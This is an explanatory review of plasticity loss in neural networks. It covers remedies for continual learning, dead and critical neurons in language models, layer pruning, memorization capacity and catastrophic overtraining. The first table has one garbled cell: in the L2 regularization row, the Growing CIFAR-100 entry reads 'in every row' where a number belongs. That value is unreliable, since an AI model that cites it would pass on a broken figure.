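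Robine and colleagues repeated both experiments in 2026. The table gives average percent test accuracy late in each sequence. "L2 init" is a method from *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) that pulls weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero.

| Method | ImageNet pairs | Growing CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.0 | 74.4 |
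| ReDo | 81.7 | 72.7 |
| L2 init | 87.2 | 76.9 |
| L2 regularization | 88.6 | in every row |
| Continual backpropagation | 88.8 | 76.7 |
| New network for each task | not run | 76.6 |

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't enough for sustained learning and needs a random component, which is a stronger claim than the ImageNet results support. L2 regularization adds no randomness, yet it did practically as well as continual backpropagation in the repeat, and a network with L2 kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks in the original experiment.

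L2 was less reliable elsewhere. With the shuffled digits, it slowed the decline without stopping it, and dead neurons kept accumulating. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk. L2 alone prevented a collapse in performance only when the penalty was so strong that the robot never improved beyond a mediocre gait. A weaker penalty combined with continual backpropagation worked better.

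### Growing weights and a shrinking learning rate

In the shuffled-digit networks, up to a quarter of the neurons died over 800 tasks. The average weight also grew, and the representations became less varied. These changes happened together, so correlation alone can't identify a cause, but there are reasons to expect each one to slow learning.

Growing weights are a problem partly because a step of fixed size changes a large weight by a smaller proportion. When weights are large, the loss also tends to curve more sharply in some directions than in others, so a learning rate that is safe in the sharply curved directions is too small for the flatter ones.

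The effect is easiest to derive for networks with normalization layers, which rescale neurons' values to mean 0 and variance 1. Layer normalization does this across the neurons of a layer for each example, and batch normalization does it for each neuron across a batch of examples. If a normalization layer follows a weight matrix, multiplying the whole matrix by c has no effect on the output. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, summarize the consequence:

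f(x; cθ) = f(x; θ), and therefore ∇f(x; cθ) = (1/c) × ∇f(x; θ)

Doubling the weights halves the gradient. Under plain gradient descent, this also halves the step, so the step's size relative to the weights falls to a quarter. Adam rescales its gradients, so the relative step size only halves. Kastner and colleagues define the effective learning rate as the nominal rate divided by the size of the weights.

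This rate falls by itself as the weight vector grows. The output doesn't depend on the vector's length, so the gradient is perpendicular to the vector, and by Pythagoras each plain gradient step Δ makes the vector longer: ‖θ + Δ‖² = ‖θ‖² + ‖Δ‖². Weight decay counteracts this growth.

### Falling rank and outdated optimizer statistics

The variety of a layer's representations has a standard measure, the effective rank. Collect the layer's outputs on many inputs in a matrix, compute its singular values σₖ (the strengths of its independent directions), and divide each by their sum to get shares pₖ. Then

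effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Dohare and colleagues suggest that training tends to find a low-rank solution for each task, which then becomes the starting point for the next. After many tasks, most neurons in a layer carry nearly the same information, and the network has few distinct features to build on.

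The curvature of the loss can also lose rank. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) lists this among the proposed causes of plasticity loss, because it leaves fewer directions for later training to use. A direction that is spare for an old task doesn't help with a new one if the new loss is also flat along it.

Adam can take huge steps just after a change of task because its running averages are out of date. Each step is roughly the learning rate times m/√v, where m is the running average of the gradient and v is that of its square. By default, m keeps 90% of its old value at each step and v keeps 99.9%. Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 0.01 and a new task raises it to 1. Ten steps later, m is 0.65 and √v is 0.10, so the step is about 6.5 times its normal size. If both averages decay at the same rate, m can never exceed √v and the spike disappears.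 Dohare and colleagues made both averages keep 99% at each step for the walking robot, which made the failure less severe. When they trained on the shuffled digits using Adam's default settings, about 60% of the neurons died early on.

### Experiments that separate the causes

Lyle and colleagues tested several of these properties, including weight size, rank and the number of dead neurons, and found that none of them explains plasticity loss in every case. They also compared gradient descent with random weight changes of the same size. Gradient descent increased the curvature of the loss and increased interference, where lowering the error on some inputs raises it on others. So the damage doesn't come merely from moving away from a well-chosen starting point.

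Their follow-up, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, produced plasticity loss in several ways. In one experiment, a network first trained on a single fixed task, learning to output random numbers for images of digits, with a constant added to every number. It then had to learn a new set of numbers. The larger the constant had been, the worse the network learned the new set. The researchers attribute this to the network storing the constant along a single direction of its features, which then becomes much larger than the others. This could also affect game-playing agents, because their estimates of future reward grow as they improve. Layer normalization reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

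Another experiment varied how abruptly the task changed. Networks memorized random labels for CIFAR-10 images, and the researchers then redrew between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time. They redrew small fractions more often to keep the total number of new labels the same. Redrawing 1% at a time did almost no harm, while larger fractions led to steeper declines. Networks with leaky ReLU declined much like the others, even though a leaky ReLU neuron always has some gradient.

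Just after the task changes, training mostly erases the network's confidence in its old answers. The updates push a neuron's sum up for all inputs or down for all of them. A ReLU neuron dies if its sum falls far enough and becomes linear if its sum rises far enough. Some neurons recover later, when the updates start to differ between inputs. Leaky ReLU reduces the effect of a downward push but doesn't stop the sums from shifting.

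The different routes led to a similar end state. The researchers compared the gradients of each network's outputs on 64 inputs. In a fresh network, the gradients for different inputs were fairly distinct. They overlapped much more in a network trained on large constants, in a ReLU network with many dead neurons, and in a leaky ReLU network. When gradients overlap this much, the network can't easily change its answer for one input without changing its answers for others.

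Because the causes are partly independent, combining remedies can help more than using one. Layer normalization keeps the sums centred, and L2 regularization limits the weight growth that normalization would otherwise allow. The combination worked best on every classification problem in the study, and accuracy tended to improve over 20 tasks. L2 regularization interfered with learning in Atari agents, so the researchers used layer normalization without it and got modest gains.

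Normalization alone doesn't reliably prevent the decline. Dohare and colleagues found that an online version of batch normalization improved early accuracy on the shuffled digits but made the later decline steeper. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) proposes that activation functions such as ReLU keep pushing neurons' sums downwards, and tests ways to block this. On the ImageNet pairs, blocking it reduced a layer-normalized network's decline from 17.8 points to 0.7. The same treatment made almost no difference on the shuffled digits (10.5 points before, 10.7 after), and a similar step made the decline slightly worse in a batch-normalized network. The paper concludes that the downward push can't explain those cases.

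### Uneven singular values

Kastner and colleagues propose another cause, which can be present even when a weight matrix's overall size is under control. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. The largest divided by the smallest is the condition number. During training, error signals travel backwards through the same matrix. If g is the error signal at a layer's output, the layer below receives

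Wᵀg = Σᵢ σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

where αᵢ is the part of g along the i-th direction on the output side and vᵢ is the matching direction on the input side. With singular values of 10 and 0.1, two equally strong error signals reach the earlier layers with a hundredfold difference in strength. This does little harm if later tasks need the same directions as earlier ones. A new task that depends on the weak directions gets hardly any signal through.

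In a network that learned one set of random CIFAR-10 labels after another, the condition number of every layer except the last grew roughly exponentially. Weight decay didn't prevent this. The first layer's largest singular value only about tripled, but more and more of the others became very small.

To test for a causal effect, Kastner and colleagues built the imbalance into new networks. They set the top d singular values of each matrix to 1 and the rest to around 0.00001, then rescaled every matrix to the same overall size. Networks with fewer large singular values needed more steps to fit a set of digits perfectly. These networks hadn't been trained on earlier tasks, so old optimizer statistics and gradual weight growth can't explain the slowdown. However, the imbalance was extreme. They also prove a lower bound on learning time for a two-layer linear network, but it grows only with the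 logarithm of the condition number.

SingularClip limits the imbalance directly. At regular intervals, it computes the singular values of every weight matrix and moves any outside the range from 1/c to c to the nearest end. With c = 2, singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the condition number falls from 100 to 4. The method changes each matrix as little as possible while keeping its singular values within the range.

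Kastner and colleagues tested a method that raises the small singular values of a network's weights and lowers the large ones, using five sequences of image tasks with 30 runs each. In all five, its average training accuracy was higher than that of six alternatives, including periodic resets and a method that restrains only the largest singular value. Raising the small singular values alone gave almost no benefit, because the weights kept growing and the effective learning rate fell. Lowering the large ones alone helped a lot, but less than doing both. The networks were small, and the comparison measured accuracy on the training data, not on new images.

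Clipping can also hurt performance. A robot-control agent that made only one update per step of experience did better with no intervention than with either SingularClip or resets. With four or eight updates per step, agents with either intervention scaled much better than the plain agent, and SingularClip beat resets throughout.

### Keeping neurons active on half their inputs

Robine and colleagues also used image tasks to test the offsets that they tried in Atari agents, which keep each neuron's firing rate within a chosen range. Their argument for a rate of one half comes from information theory. Whether a neuron fires on a given input is a yes-or-no signal, and if it fires with probability p, that signal carries

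H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.29 bits at either 0.05 or 0.95. A dead neuron and one that always fires both carry zero. Neurons can still duplicate one another, so a high total across neurons doesn't guarantee a varied representation.

On the ImageNet pairs, the researchers added the offsets to a network with batch normalization and L2 regularization, which scored 88.8% without them. A permitted range of 5–95% made no difference. Accuracy rose to 89.1% with a range of 20–80%, 89.5% with 40–60%, and 89.8% with a target of 50%. The gain from the 50% target was only one point, but it appeared in all ten task sequences. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the 50% target reached 78.0%, compared with 76.6% for networks trained from scratch, so earlier learning now helped later learning.

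However, a firing rate of 50% is not best for every neuron. The highest score on the ImageNet pairs, 91.2%, came from a network with L2 and layer normalization without a learned scale or shift. Its neurons' firing rates were spread from 0 to 100%, and forcing them to 50% lowered accuracy to 90.7%.

### Idle neurons and poor learning

As with the game-playing agents, the number of dead neurons doesn't reliably predict how well a network will learn. Dohare and colleagues found that on the shuffled digits, networks trained with dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, lost more plasticity than ordinary ones. Both kinds of network had about the same number of dead neurons, similar weights and a similar effective rank, so none of these measures explains the difference.

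Networks with almost no dormant neurons can also learn worse than others. In Robine and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, most remedies left almost no dormant neurons, but final accuracy among the remedies built on batch normalization ranged from 86.3%, when L2 init was added, to 89.8%. On CIFAR-100, a network with leaky ReLU ended 1.1 points below networks trained from scratch.

The other measures have exceptions too. On CIFAR-100, the networks with the most dormant neurons had the smallest weights, although small weights are supposed to be a good sign. Dormant neurons get no gradient, so nothing counteracts weight decay as it shrinks their weights. Effective rank separated good methods from bad ones on the ImageNet pairs but not at all on CIFAR-100. On the ImageNet pairs, it ended at 92 with ordinary training and at 257 or more in the networks with batch normalization and L2.

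A network that has many idle neurons and still learns poorly is the more important case for free capacity. After ordinary training on CIFAR-100, half the neurons in Robine and colleagues' network were dormant, and it was 2.2 points less accurate than a new network of the same size. This suggests that ordinary training could not simply use the idle neurons to learn the last few classes. Lyle and colleagues make a related distinction between the functions a network is large enough to represent and those gradient descent can reach from its current weights. The usefulness of idle neurons therefore depends on the training method as well as the network. Continual backpropagation closed the gap on CIFAR-100 by replacing about one neuron per 200 updates in the last hidden layer, without enlarging the network.

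## Inactive neurons and removable layers in language models

Most language models have one very long training run on a wide variety of text, whereas the agents and image classifiers above learned from a narrow stream of changing tasks. Researchers have still found many silent neurons in language models, and have deleted whole layers with little effect on some tests. It is hard to say how much of this capacity is spare, because a neuron can stay silent for millions of words and still be useful.

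A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens to this vector, then a feed-forward block processes each token separately and adds its result. Most of the neurons discussed here are in feed-forward blocks. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector (its outgoing weights) by its output and adds the result to the token's vector, so a neuron with an output of zero adds nothing.

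### Dead neurons in the OPT models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT, a family of public models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the ReLU activation function, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. The researchers ran more than 20 million tokens through the models, including encyclopedia articles, computer code, Reddit posts, legal texts and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

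Voita and colleagues think this is because early layers mostly handle shallow patterns such as individual words, which are limited in number. A large model has enough neurons to give many of these patterns a neuron each. In the 66-billion-parameter model they found 5,351 neurons that each responded almost only to a handful of tokens. One responded to "weather" with and without a capital letter. Later layers have to represent far more distinctions than they have neurons, so they can't reserve neurons in this way.

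On this account, some of the dead neurons could detect patterns that never appeared in the sample, a possibility Voita and colleagues acknowledge. They also found neurons that fired only on the first few tokens of an input, regardless of its content. Anyone who skipped those tokens would have counted these neurons as dead.

### What 20 million tokens can rule out

Suppose a neuron fires on each token with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it stays silent for n tokens is

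(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

In a sample of 20 million tokens, a neuron that fires on more than about one token in 6.7 million has less than a 5% chance of never firing. So if a neuron never fired in the sample, we can be fairly confident that it fires less often than that. A neuron that fires once per 20 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of never firing in the sample, so in a layer with 10,000 such neurons, about 3,700 would look dead.

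A neuron that fires once in 6.7 million tokens can still matter. Over a training run of 200 billion tokens, it would fire about 30,000 times, so gradient descent could adjust its weights many times.

The calculation is also too optimistic, because related words cluster in the same documents. A neuron for chess openings might fire fifty times in one article and not at all in the next ten thousand. If documents average 1,000 tokens, then 20 million tokens are only 20,000 separate documents, and the sample can rule out that a neuron responds to a topic only if the topic occurs in more than about one document in 6,700. It also can't rule out that the neuron responds to kinds of text that the researchers left out. The test does establish that deleting the dead neurons would change nothing on the sampled text.

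### When silent neurons stay silent

Wild and Anderson tracked the share of silent neurons during training in their six-layer ReLU model, which had 32,768 neurons per layer. The table gives the shares at the end of training.

| Layer | Active on an average token | Active at least once in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 73.0% |
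| 5 | 2.6% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 95.6% |

In the last layer, only 3% of neurons were active on a typical token, but nearly all of them were active somewhere in the batch, so it is normal for a neuron there to be inactive on a given token. In the first layer, by contrast, the share of neurons in use fell from 97% at the start of training to 13% at the end, which matches the pattern in OPT.

Very few neurons became inactive in the first 8,000 steps, although the learning rate peaked in that period. The number of inactive neurons then rose sharply and levelled off by about step 50,000. Wild and Anderson take this as evidence against the usual explanation, that a large update happens to make a neuron inactive. If that were the main cause, more neurons should have become inactive while the updates were largest.

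At step 50,000, the researchers also permanently switched off the silent neurons, with no measurable loss of accuracy. They chose these neurons, about 30% of the total, from a single batch of 8,192 tokens. Switching off a random 30% made performance collapse. One small batch was therefore enough to identify neurons that the model's average accuracy didn't depend on, even though some of them would probably have fired on other text. But the remaining neurons had another 950,000 training steps to compensate for any lost function.

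The learning rate that performed best left about 30% of neurons unused, while the lowest rate tested left 23% unused, so having more unused neurons was not associated with worse performance. This was a small model, and neurons may behave differently in large models, which are pretrained for much longer.

### Measuring activity in newer models

Most current models no longer use ReLU. A common replacement is a gated neuron, which has two sets of incoming weights, g and u, and multiplies the two results:

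a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU is smooth, like GELU. The product a can be a large positive or negative number and is almost never exactly zero. Counting zeros would therefore find practically no dead neurons in such a model, even if some were idle.

Neurons can also be classified by the sign of the gate, SiLU(g·x). Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, ran 100 million tokens of medical articles through eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families, and called a neuron active if its gate was positive. The active share dropped sharply after the first layer and then rose gradually with depth. Models fine-tuned for medicine had about the same share of active neurons as the originals, although the researchers had expected more. Mostly the same neurons were active, so the fine-tuning apparently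 didn't bring many idle neurons into use. This measure is crude because a neuron with a slightly negative gate still has some effect, which a large u·x can amplify.

Researchers can also delete weak activations and measure how much the loss rises. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

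In a reply to this line of work, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9%. The table shows the four model families that have no experts.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
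| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons required per token fell as models grew in every family. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the largest model still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. inneratom-ai also points out that the 7.8% figure excludes an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

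These figures are for one token at a time. The next token may need different neurons, as it did in Wild and Anderson's last layer, so having 92% of neurons idle on each token doesn't mean that 92% are spare.

### Deleting whole layers

Each layer of a transformer adds something to the vector it receives:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

If the addition is small, the next layer gets almost the same input without it. For example, if the vector has length 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 5, the direction changes by less than 3 degrees. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this to choose which layers to delete:

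1. Decide how many layers to remove, n.
2. Run text through the model and measure the angle between the vector that enters each layer and the vector that enters the layer n places further on.
3. Delete the block of n layers with the smallest angle and join the two ends.
4. If necessary, repair the mismatch with a short round of LoRA fine-tuning on web text.

The smallest angles were generally in the deeper part of the network, though the last layer changed its input a lot and had to stay. The researchers could remove roughly half of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers before its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell suddenly from near normal to the 25% expected from guessing. This drop came once they had removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

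Even after the repair, Llama-2-70B's loss on ordinary web text rose steadily as more layers were removed, so the half that could be removed was not entirely idle. Any amount of pruning also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge, while the deeper ones matter for higher-level computation such as mathematical reasoning.

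Later work also finds that removing layers harms reasoning, but it doesn't support such a neat division by depth. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that removing early or middle layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on maths questions. This accuracy was sensitive to removals across more of the network than accuracy on HellaSwag was. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) removed one layer at a time from three models and found that the most damaging removals for maths and code were in different places in different models. Removing a few of the layers made little difference, including some early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. Summarization was much less sensitive to the removals.

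Shrestha and colleagues then removed a quarter of the layers and fine-tuned the pruned models on answers written by the originals. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tests where it had to write out the answer. In a more favourable setting, the researchers also retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K's training problems. The scores below are percentages of GSM8K test problems solved.

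| Model | Original | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89.4 | 65.2 |
| Llama | 79.3 | 51.5 |
| Mistral | 46.1 | 11.3 |

Before retraining, the pruned Qwen and Llama models solved only 2.1% and 0.9%, so retraining recovered much of the lost performance, but far from all of it. More data alone may not be enough for full recovery. Minitron, a public model with half of its layers removed, received about 94 billion tokens of further training. After fine-tuning on the original model's answers, it still scored less than half as high as the original. Minitron differs from Shrestha and colleagues' own models in several ways, and they don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

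Pruned models often repeat themselves or ramble, which could explain failures on long answers. To check whether pruning had damaged the arithmetic itself, the researchers gave models short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy substantially. Removing certain layers of Qwen made it lose track of brackets in computer code. These layers did specific work that a multiple-choice exam barely tests.

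In other cases the knowledge survives, but the model can no longer produce the answer unaided. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) covers questions that a model could answer before pruning both in its own words and by choosing from a list. After pruning, the model could still choose the right answer but no longer produce it for 39% of these questions in Swahili, 35% in Arabic, 34% in Russian and 12% in English. Some of those choices will be lucky guesses, but the rest look like latent ability. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that layer pruning also harms test-time scaling, the improvement a model gets from doing more computation before it answers.

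### A few critical neurons

Some parts of a language model matter far more than others. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would ruin a model. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activity changed, and set them to zero one after another until the model's perplexity was at least ten times as high. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

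In Qwen2.5-72B, three neurons were enough to raise perplexity from about 10 to 22,400. Three were also enough in Gemma-7B, where perplexity rose from 10 to more than 10²¹. The number was higher in other models, up to 45 in Qwen2.5-32B. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy fell to zero on all seven benchmarks tested. Most of the critical "neurons" were outputs of a feed-forward block's last matrix, each a single element of the vector the block adds to the token's vector, so they are not directly comparable with the neurons that Voita and colleagues counted.

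Llama-3.2-1B had four critical neurons, and the researchers tested every combination of them.

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| none | 17.9 |
| any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| all four | about 1.6 million |

Deleting neurons one at a time and measuring the damage would have made each of these four look nearly expendable. Any estimate of spare capacity that adds up separate deletions has the same problem, because components can compensate for one another's loss until too many are gone.

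In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar sets by looking for neurons that were strongly active on four very different prompts. They count every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they identified 90 such neurons, or 0.0072% of the total. Switching them off reduced scores to zero on tests of general knowledge, maths, code and multilingual questions, while switching off 90 random neurons made little difference. Replacing their activity with its average was just as damaging, so the model depends on how that activity varies from token to token.

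Perplexity was not always a good measure of the damage. When the researchers switched off the corresponding neurons in Qwen3-8B, its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, but the model scored zero on all four tests.

Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned models by changing only the weights of these very active neurons. The gains on maths and safety tasks matched or exceeded those from full fine-tuning, and the models kept more of their other abilities. Later training can evidently work by changing the most active neurons, without needing idle ones. Other methods prune weights to make room for new tasks.

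### How many bits a parameter holds

Another approach is to compare how much information a model stores with its size. In *Physics of Language Models, Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies. They chose each detail at random from a known list, so they could count the information exactly. A birthplace chosen from 200 cities, for example, carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

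In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained language models on random sequences, which can only be memorized because they contain no patterns to learn. They measured memorization by how much better a trained model could compress the sequences. Total memorization rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. With real text, models memorized individual examples until they reached this limit, then began to rely more on general patterns.

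The two figures differ partly because the first is based on facts a model can recall from biographies, and the second on exact sequences. By these estimates, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 2 to 3.6 gigabytes. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is less than 0.002 bits per token. The training data contains far more detail than the model can store, so in this sense the model is probably close to full.

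A full model can still learn something new by losing something old, and nobody will notice the loss if the detail is obscure enough. Estimates of bits per parameter also don't show that every part of the network is in use, because they average over all parameters, including those of any neurons that training left inactive. They describe what a particular training method achieved, and a method that kept more neurons active might store more. The estimates are therefore more useful as a rough limit on how many facts a model can hold than as a measure of its free capacity.

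### What a rarely active neuron may be for

Whether a quiet neuron is spare depends on what it does when it fires. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe a model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to split a model's activity into simpler features. This was one of several studies in 2026 that challenged how many researchers had thought about neurons for years. They believed that language models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have more concepts than neurons, in which case a single neuron's activity would reveal little about its purpose.

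In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, since a gated neuron can fire in both directions. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents these numbers as rough because they depend on how weak an activation is included and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

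Tigges and colleagues likewise report that most neurons have a single function or one that clearly dominates. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied the narrower question of what a neuron contributes to the output at a given moment. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still be useful in unrelated contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for naming John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for naming the writer of John's Gospel.

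There is some evidence that a neuron's strongest activations show only part of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of an image classifier one by one. On average, the 10% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 31% of its total effect. Deleting weak activations in Qwen3.6 raised loss by 2.9%, which suggests that language models depend on them less than the image classifier did, but still depend on them somewhat.

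If most neurons have one main function, a rarely active neuron is more likely to be specialized than useless. Average loss is a poor way to tell the two apart. Suppose a neuron fires once per million tokens and lowers the loss by 1 each time. Deleting it raises the average loss by one millionth, too little to notice, but may remove most of the model's information about some drug interaction.

A more promising test is to search for text that activates the neuron. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe neurons and then write text that fit the descriptions. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. If a similar search activated an apparently dead neuron, it would show that the neuron was only rarely active. If a thorough search failed, that would be better evidence that the neuron is dead than finding no activation on a random sample, though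 still not proof.

A specialist neuron may also be useful to later training because of the function it already performs. In the companion article *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base models and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining. A neuron that rarely fired before fine-tuning but fires often afterwards may therefore be performing the same function in more contexts.

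## Language models that learn less after longer pretraining

Developers now pretrain language models on far more text than the common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter recommends. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 received nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The extra text makes a better base model, but it could also make the model harder to change after its release, because image classifiers learned worse after long training. Researchers have found a small effect of this kind in language models, and it depends a good deal on how the pretraining was done.

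### Fine-tuning the same model at different ages

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used six of the checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) published by the developers of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters. These checkpoints had been trained on between 41 billion and about 3 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned each one on 180,000 instructions with good answers, using the learning rate that gave that checkpoint the best score for following instructions.

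The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but the fine-tuned versions did not. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its overall performance matched that of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the drop was only 2–3%. Each result is an average of three fine-tuning runs, but all the checkpoints come from a single pretraining run.

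The researchers also fine-tuned the checkpoints to answer questions about images. With more pretraining, the fine-tuned models scored higher on the image questions but lost more of their older text skills. For example, they did worse on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. The researchers found no catastrophic overtraining in models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

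The drop in following instructions is plasticity loss, and the drop in science scores is forgetting. In the image experiment, only forgetting got worse.

### Why longer training makes a model more sensitive

Springer and colleagues argue that this happens because a model becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights the longer it trains. They tested this on new models of 15 to 90 million parameters, trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, perplexity on web text rose more in models with longer pretraining. Extra pretraining still helped at first, but eventually the growing sensitivity outweighed the base model's improvement. This happened sooner with larger noise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

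A smaller learning rate limits the damage, but it can also limit what the model learns. Even when the researchers chose the best learning rate for each new task, perplexity on web text eventually got worse with longer pretraining for four of six datasets, and perplexity on the new task itself got worse for two.

They also worked out a simple case, a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Let σₙ be the strength of the n-th feature, d the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Learning the feature lowers the loss by σₙ². But the noise now has another feature to distort, which raises the expected loss by 2dγ²σₙ. The loss of the noisy network therefore changes by

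(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 removes 4 from the loss and adds 1 through noise, so learning it lowers the loss even with noise. A feature of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds 0.1, so learning it improves the undisturbed network but makes the noisy one worse. Longer training adds more of these weak features.

Sensitivity to weight changes is closely related to spare directions, along which the loss has almost no curvature. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, estimate the forgetting caused by a small weight change Δ from the curvature of the pretraining loss:

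increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × (curvature along Δ)

Random noise moves the weights in all directions at once, so greater sensitivity to small noise means that the average curvature has risen. This doesn't show that the model has run out of spare directions, because a few directions could have become much steeper while most stayed flat. Springer and colleagues also found that large weight changes did substantially more damage than this curvature-based approximation predicts, so a direction that is spare for a small change may not be spare for a large one.

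### The role of the learning rate

Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on. The later OLMo checkpoints had therefore trained at a lower rate as well as on more tokens, and either could have made them more sensitive. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the falling learning rate is the main reason.

Their argument starts with gradient descent in a valley of curvature λ. Each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η, so a high learning rate keeps the network out of sharply curved regions, and lowering the rate lets the network settle in sharper ones. Language models train on random batches with more complicated optimizers, so 2/η is only a rough guide for them.

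Two of the models Rofin and colleagues examined, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), were trained at a constant learning rate until a final period of decay. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant period and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped at that point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

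In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models with and without learning-rate decay. The models trained without decay did better after fine-tuning, even where decay had produced the better base model.

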